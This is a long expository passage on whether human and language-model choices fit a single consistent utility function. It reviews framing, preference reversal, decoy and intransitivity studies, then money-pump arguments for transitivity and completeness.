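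Someone can therefore use the same utility function for every decision and still make choices that fit no increasing utility function over total wealth. This can happen when the function values gains and losses separately and the person applies it to one gamble at a time.

Narrow bracketing also affects the evidence from insurance. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, note that every field study of risk preferences covered by a 2018 review assumed narrow bracketing. If some people consider their risks together, this assumption can make a consistent person look inconsistent. For example, an employee with generous disability insurance might reasonably take more risk with their retirement savings. A researcher who analysed the two choices separately could conclude that the employee had two different risk attitudes.

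## How far do wording, method of asking and the options on offer change preferences?

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with two linked gambles, people chose differently when the gambles were described differently, even though the amounts and probabilities stayed the same. People also choose differently in a single decision when the wording changes, when they have to name a price, or when an option they don't want is added. Their preferences may be coherent under each set of conditions and still not fit one utility function.

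### Saving 200 people or losing 400

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One group of students chose between two programmes:

- A: 200 people will be saved.
- B: there is a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

A second group had a different pair:

- C: 400 people will die.
- D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

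In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, A. In the second, only 22% chose the certain option, C, although it has the same result as A. Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups had similar preferences, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

Some researchers doubt that A and C are the same option, because A doesn't mention the other 400 people and C doesn't mention the other 200. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, A is better than C, so choosing A in one version and D in the other is consistent. A also mentions only a good outcome and C only a bad one, while both gambles mention a good and a bad outcome. Someone who prefers certain good news to a gamble, and a gamble to certain bad news, would choose A and D without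 doing any arithmetic.

*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 18 combinations of descriptions, nine in each frame. Much of the variation in people's choices depended on whether the descriptions sounded good or bad. But some framing effect remained even when both options mentioned all their outcomes, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved". This was unexpected, and only 97 participants had seen the complete descriptions. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who closely matched the American population. Of these, 477 saw complete descriptions, and the framing effect persisted. Mandel's reading can't easily explain that result, because "200" can't mean "at least 200" when the description accounts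 for all 600 people.

Query theory attributes framing effects to the order in which thoughts come to mind. A person looks for reasons to choose one option and then reasons to choose the other, and finding the first set makes the second harder to recall. A frame can therefore change a choice by changing which option the person considers first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 27 papers on risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and choices between options with several attributes. Frames affected the order of people's thoughts by 0.34 standard deviations on average. When experimenters changed that order themselves, the effect of the frame on choices fell from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations.

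The order of thoughts therefore seems to explain a large part of framing effects, but not all of them. This makes it harder to treat a frame as a domain with its own fixed utility function, because the same person in the same frame may choose differently after thinking about the options in a different order.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People's preferences can also depend on how they express them. Consider these two bets:

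- The probability bet, or P-bet, gives an 80% chance of £12.
- The dollar bet, or $-bet, gives a 25% chance of £50.

We can ask someone to choose between the bets, or to say how much money they would consider as good as each one. If one utility function determines both answers, the person should give the higher price to the bet they choose. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people chose the P-bet but gave the $-bet a higher price. Very few people did the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in Las Vegas.

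The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that participants had little reason to answer carefully. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with stronger incentives and stricter controls, expecting these preference reversals to disappear or become much rarer. The reversals persisted. In a common incentive scheme, the participant names a selling price for the bet, and the experimenter then draws a random price. If the random price is higher, the participant receives that amount. Otherwise, they play the bet. Naming too high a price risks losing a good offer, and naming too low a price risks selling the bet for too little.

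A reversal could mean that the person's choices form a cycle, or that their prices don't match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to separate these explanations in 1990. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but prices the P-bet at £9 and the $-bet at £15. We then offer them a choice between each bet and a sum between the two prices, such as £11:

- If they choose the $-bet over £11 and £11 over the P-bet, their prices match these choices. But they also chose the P-bet over the $-bet, so their choices form a cycle.
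- If they choose £11 over the $-bet, their price for the $-bet was too high to match their choices.
- If they choose the P-bet over £11, their price for the P-bet was too low.

Tversky and colleagues attributed most reversals to overpriced $-bets, some to underpriced P-bets, and perhaps 5–10% to cycles, according to Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017). Loomes and Pogrebna object that participants' payment depended only on which bet they had priced higher, so they had no reason to get the amounts right. They also argue that each person's choices may form a cycle only for a narrow range of sums, which an experiment with a few fixed sums can easily miss.

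### Could random choice explain the reversals?

People often answer the same question differently when they face it again, so some preference reversals must be accidental. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), researchers usually check for this by comparing the share of people who choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher with the share who do the opposite. Loomes and Pogrebna show that random choice can also produce a large difference between these shares, so such a difference doesn't rule out accidents.

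Suppose a person values the $-bet and the P-bet at the same sum and is equally likely to choose either, but chooses more erratically between the $-bet and money than between the P-bet and money. When we offer them a somewhat larger sum instead of one of the bets, they still choose the $-bet 27% of the time and the P-bet 7%. The probability that they choose the $-bet over the sum, the sum over the P-bet and the P-bet over the $-bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 2.6%. The first cycle is almost five times as common, even though the person has no underlying preference for either bet.

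To test whether this explains real reversals, Loomes and Pogrebna gave 184 people the two bets above. Participants chose between the bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of several sums of money, which let the researchers estimate the sum at which a participant would choose the bet half the time. Finally, participants stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider.

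| | Value inferred from choices | Value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the P-bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Average for the $-bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People with the usual reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

With the inferred values, only 7% of participants had a reversal of either kind, so random choice and cycles can't explain most of the reversals that appear when people state values. Most strikingly, 85 people valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay, but chose the P-bet all eight times.

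People were consistent within each method, however. Those who stated a high value for this $-bet also tended to state a high value for another one (rank correlation 0.915), but the correlation between the stated and inferred values of the same $-bet was only 0.165. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that people use different mental processes to choose and to state values. They don't assume that the choices reveal true preferences and the prices are wrong. The difference still matters for public policy, because a government that ranks projects by how much people say they would pay might fund ones those people wouldn't choose.

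Some people also choose at random on purpose. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), participants compared a bet with various alternatives. They could pay 0.10 yuan to pick an option themselves or let a computer pick one at random for free. Anyone with a clear preference should pay if the better option is worth enough more to justify the fee. Most participants let the computer decide for some range of alternatives. They may have had incomplete preferences between the options, or had a ranking but been unsure what it was.

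If this deliberate randomness explained preference reversals, it should affect choices and valuations in the same way. Shi and colleagues estimated how random each participant's answers were and simulated the experiment a million times. The simulations reproduced the number of reversals and the difference between the two kinds when they estimated randomness separately for each task, but reproduced neither when they used the same randomness for both.

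Researchers still disagree about why stated values are so high for $-bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people start from the prize and don't adjust far enough for the chance of winning nothing. Another theory is that a large prize stands out more when people see a bet alone, because they compare it with having nothing. If so, showing people a second bet while they value the first should reduce reversals, but it had no measurable effect in two preregistered experiments.

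### Adding an option to the menu

A third option can change how people choose between the first two. Suppose flat A scores 7 for size and 4 for location, while flat B scores 4 for size and 7 for location. Psychologists have concentrated on three effects:

| Effect | Added flat (size, location) | How it compares with A | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | (6, 3) | Worse in both respects | A gains on B |
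| Compromise | (10, 1) | More extreme, so A is now in the middle | A gains on B |
| Similarity | (7.1, 3.9) | Almost identical and about as good | B gains on A |

Researchers call the added flat in the attraction effect a decoy and flat A its target. The decoy is worse than A in both respects but larger than B, so only A looks clearly better than the decoy.

"Gains" can refer to relative or absolute share. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 50 choose each. After we add the third flat from the compromise example, 48 choose A, 32 choose B and 20 choose the new one. A's relative share, counting only those who chose A or B, has risen from 50% to 60%, but its absolute share has fallen from 50% to 48%. This could happen even if everyone has a fixed ranking, because 18 of the people who chose the new flat might otherwise have chosen B and the other two A.

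If 60 people chose A from all three flats, at least ten of them would have chosen B when only A and B were available. Those people would have violated the weak axiom, so no fixed ranking could explain their choices. The same reasoning applies to one person who randomly switches between several rankings. Adding an option can change the ratio of that person's chances of choosing A and B, but it can't make A more likely.

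In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 2,293 people to choose among products such as flats, laptops and paper towels. Earlier experiments had found the attraction effect with some displays but not others, so the researchers tested 24 combinations of format, layout and order. The target's relative share was significantly above half in 23 of them. In the other it was 54%, which was not significantly above half. On average, participants chose the target about 1.5 times as often as its competitor. The effect was stronger with numbers than with bar graphs, and weaker when the competitor appeared between the target and the decoy.

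Hasan and colleagues measured only relative shares in these tests, but we can estimate the absolute change. Each option served as the target equally often, so without a decoy the average target would have had a 50% share. If 5–10% of choices went to the decoy, as in earlier studies, a relative share of 60% means an absolute share of 54–57%. The rise would be modest, but too large for fixed rankings to explain.

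*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three context effects reliably changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects raised absolute shares only weakly. An earlier meta-analysis of 83 comparisons found that options gained both relative and absolute share when they became the compromise. Another meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, gives a possible reason for such differences. Decoys changed the relative shares of all kinds of brands but raised the target's absolute share only for higher-quality brands.

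Decoys can also make the target less popular. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reports an experiment with a small set of consumer products in which decoys reliably did this, whether or not they were very similar to the target. The attraction effect may also depend on clearly visible attributes. Hasan and colleagues discuss earlier studies that found no effect when people chose between photographs of fruit, with a mouldy or bruised piece as the decoy, or between films they knew only by title. A learner therefore can't correct for decoys by subtracting a standard amount from the target's share.

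### Do people have intransitive preferences?

Framing, reversals and context effects all involve a change in the question. A person whose choices form a cycle even when every question has the same form would be a harder case for utility theory. In 1969, Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a circle, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to notice.

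Tversky expected people to ignore this difference in the chance of winning when they compared neighbouring gambles, and so to choose the larger prize. He expected them to choose the better chance when they compared the first and last gambles, because that difference was too large to ignore. Together, these choices form a cycle. Several participants did choose this way most of the time, but Tversky had first tested 18 people and kept the eight who seemed most likely to do so.

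Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who questioned the evidence for intransitive preferences in people and animals, objected to this way of counting because a person whose ranking is always transitive can still produce a cycle of majority choices if the ranking varies. Suppose the person choosing among the bank, the laboratory and the school ranks them by pay, interest or location, each a third of the time. They could then choose the bank over the laboratory, the laboratory over the school, and the school over the bank, each two thirds of the time.

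Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a weaker condition, which any mixture of rankings must satisfy. For any three options,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P is the probability of each choice. This holds because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. For the three jobs the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. If the person had made each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, the sum would be 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain it.

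Michael Birnbaum replied in 2011 that people with cyclic preferences can still satisfy the condition. Someone might prefer the bank to the laboratory, the laboratory to the school and the school to the bank on half of all days, and have the opposite preferences on the other days. Every probability is then 50% and the sum is 0.5, so this person passes, even though they never have a transitive ranking. To detect the cycles, researchers have to look at which answers occur together, because the average rates don't reveal them.

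Most of the evidence still suggests that strong cycles are rare in people. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the existing literature, violations mostly involve options of nearly equal value, and gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random answers. Loomes and Pogrebna's data fit this pattern. When they inferred values from choices, few reversals remained. Most of these were in the usual direction, so they may reflect real cycles, but the differences in value were small.

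### Does one utility function fit a language model?

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. These models are convenient to study because researchers can ask one thousands of questions without its earlier answers affecting later ones.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around its own average. The fit was better for larger language models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same method on seven newer language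 models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This makes a model that always picks the first option appear indifferent, although its answers depend entirely on the order. Combining answers can also hide cycles, as in Birnbaum's example, where opposite cycles cancel out.

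*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without combining their answers. The models compared violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, two at a time and chose the worse one. Each model completed 12 sets of comparisons, one for each of six levels of severity in each order of the options. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the majority choice for every pair. Only 13 sets satisfied the conditions for a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or which triples of principles formed cycles, in 26 of 30 cases.

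When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. One of the four, Gemini, did not satisfy the conditions for a mixture of rankings in any of its 12 sets, but its averages did. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities for the model's first word or word fragment, before it could reason, so models that reason first might be more consistent.

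In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models whose parameters are public and found inconsistencies even when they kept the wording and the order fixed. If a model has one utility for each option and the same kind of random error for all of them, and it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. For example, if it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

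This rule doesn't apply to the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it lets the amount of random error differ between outcomes. If the utilities of A and B are very stable and C's varies a lot, A may beat B almost every time but beat C less often, even if C is worse than B on average. But the model can't produce a cycle of majority choices like the one about the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

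Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted choices better than one ranking, and suggest that a language model contains many perspectives. The rankings in a mixture need not represent different values, though. It took almost five rankings to describe one model's answers about which American cities have larger populations. Since that question has a correct answer, the different rankings probably reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. A mixture can also predict choices better than one ranking and still fit poorly, and most of the sets in Wasson and colleagues' experiment ruled out a mixture.

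### When a model has to name a price

A language model whose choices fit one utility function may still give answers that conflict with it when asked in another way. A 2026 experiment tested four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) for preference reversals, using 25,920 calls. In each call, a model either chose between two gambles or named a selling price for one of them. With the least reasoning, the choice and the prices disagreed 48% of the time. The model chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 39% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. With the most reasoning, these two rates fell to 25% and 5%.

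Because the calls were separate, some answers would disagree even if the two methods produced the same preferences on average. But at the highest reasoning settings, at least 27% of the answers would still have disagreed however favourably the choices and prices were matched. Disagreements were rare when one gamble was better in every respect, so the models could compare gambles. Most of the conflict arose when they had to weigh a better chance of winning against a larger prize.

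This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who tested only choices. A utility function can fit one method of asking well without fitting another.

Ford and colleagues tested whether models give consistent prices on behalf of a user. They described a person's preferences to six models and asked what the person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If one flight is worth $400 to the person and another $340, the gap should be $60 in both kinds of answer. None of the six models gave answers that fitted a single set of dollar values. Depending on the model, the two kinds of answer differed significantly in 42–88% of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2–12.5%.

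The typical error of the best-fitting values was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments but 19–45% for hotels. Averaging 15 answers to each question did not remove these conflicts. Some conflicts also appeared among questions of the same kind, when the differences along a chain of offers didn't add up to the model's direct comparison of the first and last offers. The same loop test applies to margins on a network.

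Models also value outcomes differently when they see them side by side. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how good or bad the outcomes of gambles would feel. When they rated outcomes separately, each further increase in the amount changed their ratings less. Gains also counted for more than equal losses, the reverse of the usual human pattern. When they saw several outcomes together, their ratings rose in proportion to the amounts. When models chose between gambles, the extra weight on gains largely disappeared.

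Adding options can also change a model's answers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) studies a system that sorts messages to a bank and other texts into categories. Adding a near-copy of a category changed the top answer for 15% of the bank messages, and adding other categories changed it for 5–6%. An added category took probability from the one it resembled (the similarity effect), but there was no attraction effect. Sorting messages isn't the same as having preferences, but someone who used such a system to rank options would face the same problem.

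A utility function fitted to a model's choices may not predict how the model acts to bring about the outcomes it chose. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Independent judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred that work 77% of the time. The models could improve their work, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly didn't lead them to do so.

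### Noise, frames and cycles

Repeating the same question many times helps distinguish three obstacles to a single utility function. If a person's answers vary but their choice rates settle on a consistent ranking, the obstacle is noise. One utility function with random error may still fit all the rates, and more data will improve the estimate of it. Mosteller and Nogee found this kind of variation in 1951, when they offered people the same gambles over several weeks and acceptance rates rose gradually with the prize. Noise is more troublesome if the person is switching between rankings, because the averages may then form a cycle, as they did for the three jobs, or give a ranking that the person never had.

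More data won't remove a systematic effect of how the question is asked. The people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment would probably have kept stating values of about £18 for the $-bet while choosing as if it were worth about £7. A utility function can be fitted to each method, but the two functions rank the same bets in opposite orders, so no single utility function agrees with both. The Allais patterns, by contrast, allow a single ranking of all gambles.

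Counting "the $-bet when choosing" and "the $-bet when naming a price" as different options would restore consistency, as redescribing the three Californian cities did, but we could then infer nothing from someone's choices about the prices they would name. We also can't tell which of their answers, if any, are mistakes just from knowing that the answers depend on the frame.

Someone who reliably chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, even when every question has the same form, has no local utility function to combine with others. The evidence that people have such cyclic preferences is weak and mostly concerns options of similar value. In Wasson and colleagues' tests of language models, no ranking agreed with the majority choices in 24 of the 60 sets, even though the wording and the order were fixed within each set.

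## Must a rational agent have one consistent utility function?

People whose choices fit no single utility function may still be choosing reasonably. Showing otherwise requires an argument that their preferences are defective by their own standards, whatever they want. The best-known argument is that someone else could exploit such preferences to take their money.

### The dean's three contracts

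The example goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it with prices. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year, but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract:

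| Change of contract | Gain | Loss | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full to assistant | $1,000 a year | Prestige | $20 |
| Assistant to associate | Prestige | $500 a year | $40 |
| Associate to full | Prestige | $500 a year | $60 |

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this. They would accept the third change if they got that far, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship and $60 less. They would rather keep the assistant post, so they accept the first change and refuse the second. They have then paid $20 for a job they prefer to the one they started with.

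But the dean can exploit even this candidate with a different series of offers, each of which comes only if the candidate has refused the previous one:

1. Pay $20, keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. Take the associate post for free.
3. Take the assistant post for free.

The candidate would accept the third offer, because they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. They would also accept the second offer, because refusing it would leave them with the assistant post, and they prefer the associate post. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave them with the associate post. If they prefer the full professorship to the associate post by more than $20, they pay for it, although they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

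Earlier money pumps for people who look ahead relied on a doubtful assumption, that a person would go on trusting their own rationality even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), avoid it with a series like this one, in which every recommended choice ends the offers. The argument still needs several premises:

- Anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay something, however little, to get it.
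- A rational person works out what they would choose later and takes that into account now.
- Only the options that are still open matter to a choice, and not those the person has already passed up.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferences that would make someone act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

### Nobody offers the trades, or the agent sticks to a plan

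Most people will never meet such a dean. The last premise makes this irrelevant, and Gustafsson defends that premise by saying that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. But he doesn't claim that cycles are costly in practice. Someone who wants to know whether a cycle is worth fixing, or whether competition will eliminate it, still has to find out how often such trades arise.

The candidate could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and stick to that plan. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when they still prefer the assistant post. Gustafsson considers several ways in which the plan might hold:

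- The candidate refuses the post despite preferring it. He replies that their preferences already cover everything they care about, so nothing is left to justify refusing.
- Making the plan changes their preferences. This saves the money but concedes that the original preferences had to go.
- Making the plan leaves them unable to accept. This adds an option that the original problem didn't include, and it could come at a price.
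- They care about keeping to their plans. He considers this irrational because their reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

These objections depend heavily on the premise that only open options matter, which defenders of plans deny. The candidate who sticks to the plan gets the full professorship and keeps all their money, while the one who reconsiders at every step ends up with the same job and $20 less. It seems odd to call the first candidate irrational. However, the plan succeeds only by overriding the candidate's preferences, and a candidate who needs protection from their own preferences has a reason to question them. The dispute isn't settled. Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that some authors reject this kind of backward reasoning and that others reject transitivity itself.

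Another objection is that an endless series of offers can leave even someone with sensible preferences worse off than they could have been. Suppose someone offers the candidate one raise after another, but anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a fee. Wherever the candidate stops, one more raise would have been better. They can't avoid missing a sure gain, although there is nothing wrong with preferring more money. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a sure gain. He argues that foresight prevents such payments even in an endless series, because anyone who expected to accept every raise would refuse the first.

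### Beyond cycles

A money pump can also work against someone whose preferences contain no cycle. Someone with Allais's common-ratio pattern, for example, prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose they hold a ticket with a 25% chance of leading to the 80% gamble, which gives them a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If the ticket comes up, they can swap the gamble for $3,000. They know they would swap, so they effectively hold a 25% chance of $3,000, which they like less. They would therefore pay a small fee now to cancel the swap, even though they could turn it down later for free.

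Gustafsson uses money pumps like this one to defend the independence axiom. He has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. Someone who wouldn't accept any risk of death for a second chocolate bar would pay a fixed amount to remove such a risk, however small it was. That preference is unusual if taken literally, but the person does get a lower risk of death for their money.

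### Which preference should change?

The candidate can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Assistant over full | Full, associate, assistant |
| Associate over assistant | Assistant, full, associate |
| Full over associate | Associate, assistant, full |

As with the ring of four options, each repair puts a different option first. The lost $60 is equally good evidence against all three preferences, so the argument shows that something must change but not what. The candidate could also stop ranking one pair, such as the full and assistant posts. This would break the cycle without reversing any preference but leave their preferences incomplete.

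### Must a rational agent rank every pair?

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) notes. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses the standard counterexample, a choice between careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer. It seems reasonable to judge neither career at least as good as the other.

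In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) explains how to tell whether someone is indifferent between two options or can't rank them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if a dollar is added to the egg.

This suggests a way to exploit the gap, an idea Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. In each swap, they don't consider what they get worse than what they give up, yet they end up losing a dollar. But unlike the candidate with cyclic preferences, they could have refused either swap without acting against any preference.

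Thornley proposes that the person never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. This rule always prevents the loss. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the person would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. He proves that the rule never conflicts with their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they look ahead. Suppose the rule excluded B, because B is worse than A, which they turned down earlier, and left them with C, which they like less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Every option at this point would then be worse than A, and someone who looked ahead would never have given up A to get there.

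The rule doesn't help the candidate in the same way. If they refused the dean's first two offers, the rule would forbid them to take the assistant post, because they like it less than the associate post they had just refused. They would have to keep the full professorship even though they prefer the assistant post.

Gustafsson has a stronger pump for incomplete preferences. Suppose the person owns the egg and can't rank it against the album, even if either comes with a small fee. They receive four offers, again one at a time until they accept one:

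1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

He argues that a rational person shouldn't continue if continuing might leave them worse off than stopping and can't lead to anything they prefer. They might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks ending up with the album and a fee. They should therefore take the album at the third offer. At the second offer, they might pay $2 or continue to the album. Since refusing the first offer risks paying $2 instead of $1 and can't lead to anything they prefer, they should pay the $1.

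But they could refuse all four offers and keep the egg without acting against a preference. Under Thornley's rule they would never pay, since they wouldn't accept the $2 fee after refusing the $1 fee. Gustafsson replies that an offer they can no longer accept is no reason to refuse the current one, and that they should take the precaution even if they are certain how they would choose later. They would then be paying $1 to protect themselves from a choice they know they won't make. This argument is much less convincing than the one against cycles. Its weakness also matters for the rest of his case, because his arguments for full transitivity, the standard independence axiom and continuity assume completeness, though his argument against strict cycles does not.

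### Several utilities that must agree

The programmer and AI researcher John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences by modelling an agent as a committee, whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change. The committee has no single utility function, but it never goes round in circles, because every change benefits all the members. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this defence fails. In their example, two people share a pizza:

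| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, they would move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni. David would gain 2 from the first change and lose 1 from the second, while John would lose 1 and then gain 2.

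One of these changes might come up more often than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract that allows each change with some probability. With the right probabilities, the pair has anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. For example, both members must expect the same offers, and both consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade.

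In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that an agent can avoid such losses by planning. Under his rule, the agent looks at the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent who follows this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another available one, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences need only satisfy Suzumura's condition, which holds exactly when some complete ranking agrees with them. To avoid sure losses, an agent's preferences must allow a complete ranking, but the agent doesn't have to adopt one. For example, someone who ranks fruits among themselves and dairy products among themselves, but doesn't rank any fruit against any dairy product, meets the condition.

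A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that an agent following the rule still completes its preferences, but does so all at the first step. The objection is partly right. If the pizza committee can randomize among a finite number of plans, any plan that can't be made better for one member without being made worse for the other maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Once the committee has chosen a plan for everything it will ever face, an observer could predict its behaviour with one utility function. But the committee could equally well have chosen a plan with different weights. Petersen compares the committee to a mule that can't rank hay against water. When the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay from the start.

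Other arguments for completeness don't involve money pumps. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, consider what is good for people, which may differ from what they prefer. They start from two principles:

- One gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.
- A gamble is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good.

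With modest further assumptions, these principles rule out gaps in value. Anyone who defends such gaps must therefore reject a plausible claim about risk, whether or not anyone can exploit the gaps.

### Describing the options more finely

The cycle among the three Californian cities disappeared once the options included the day of the week, and other apparent inconsistencies disappear in the same way. In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a dinner guest offered the last apple in a bowl politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple shouldn't make the first more attractive than nothing, so the guest's choices seem to violate the weak axiom. But if "the last apple" and "an apple" are different options, a utility function that assigns value to good manners can explain both choices.

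In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the longer menu, so tea with this person no longer looks like the same option. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to achieve.

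Gustafsson discusses a cycle in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing mountaineering would be cowardly. If we separate "home, having refused Rome" from "home, having refused the mountains", the three preferences no longer conflict. But a complete ranking must also compare mountaineering with "home, having refused Rome", and nobody can face that choice, because anyone who could go mountaineering would be refusing the mountains by staying at home. Gustafsson replies that what matters is whether staying at home is cowardly, and that a person could choose between mountaineering and staying at home in circumstances where it isn't. If they still preferred mountaineering, the cycle would return.

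The dean's candidate could also do this, by saying that they dislike "the full professorship, having paid for what I could have kept". If we put no limits on such descriptions, the options become entire histories again, and any behaviour maximizes some utility function. We can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. Such a function fits the candidate who keeps paying the dean, and we could construct one for a falling stone too. But we can't use it to predict anything, because we can construct it only after seeing what happened.

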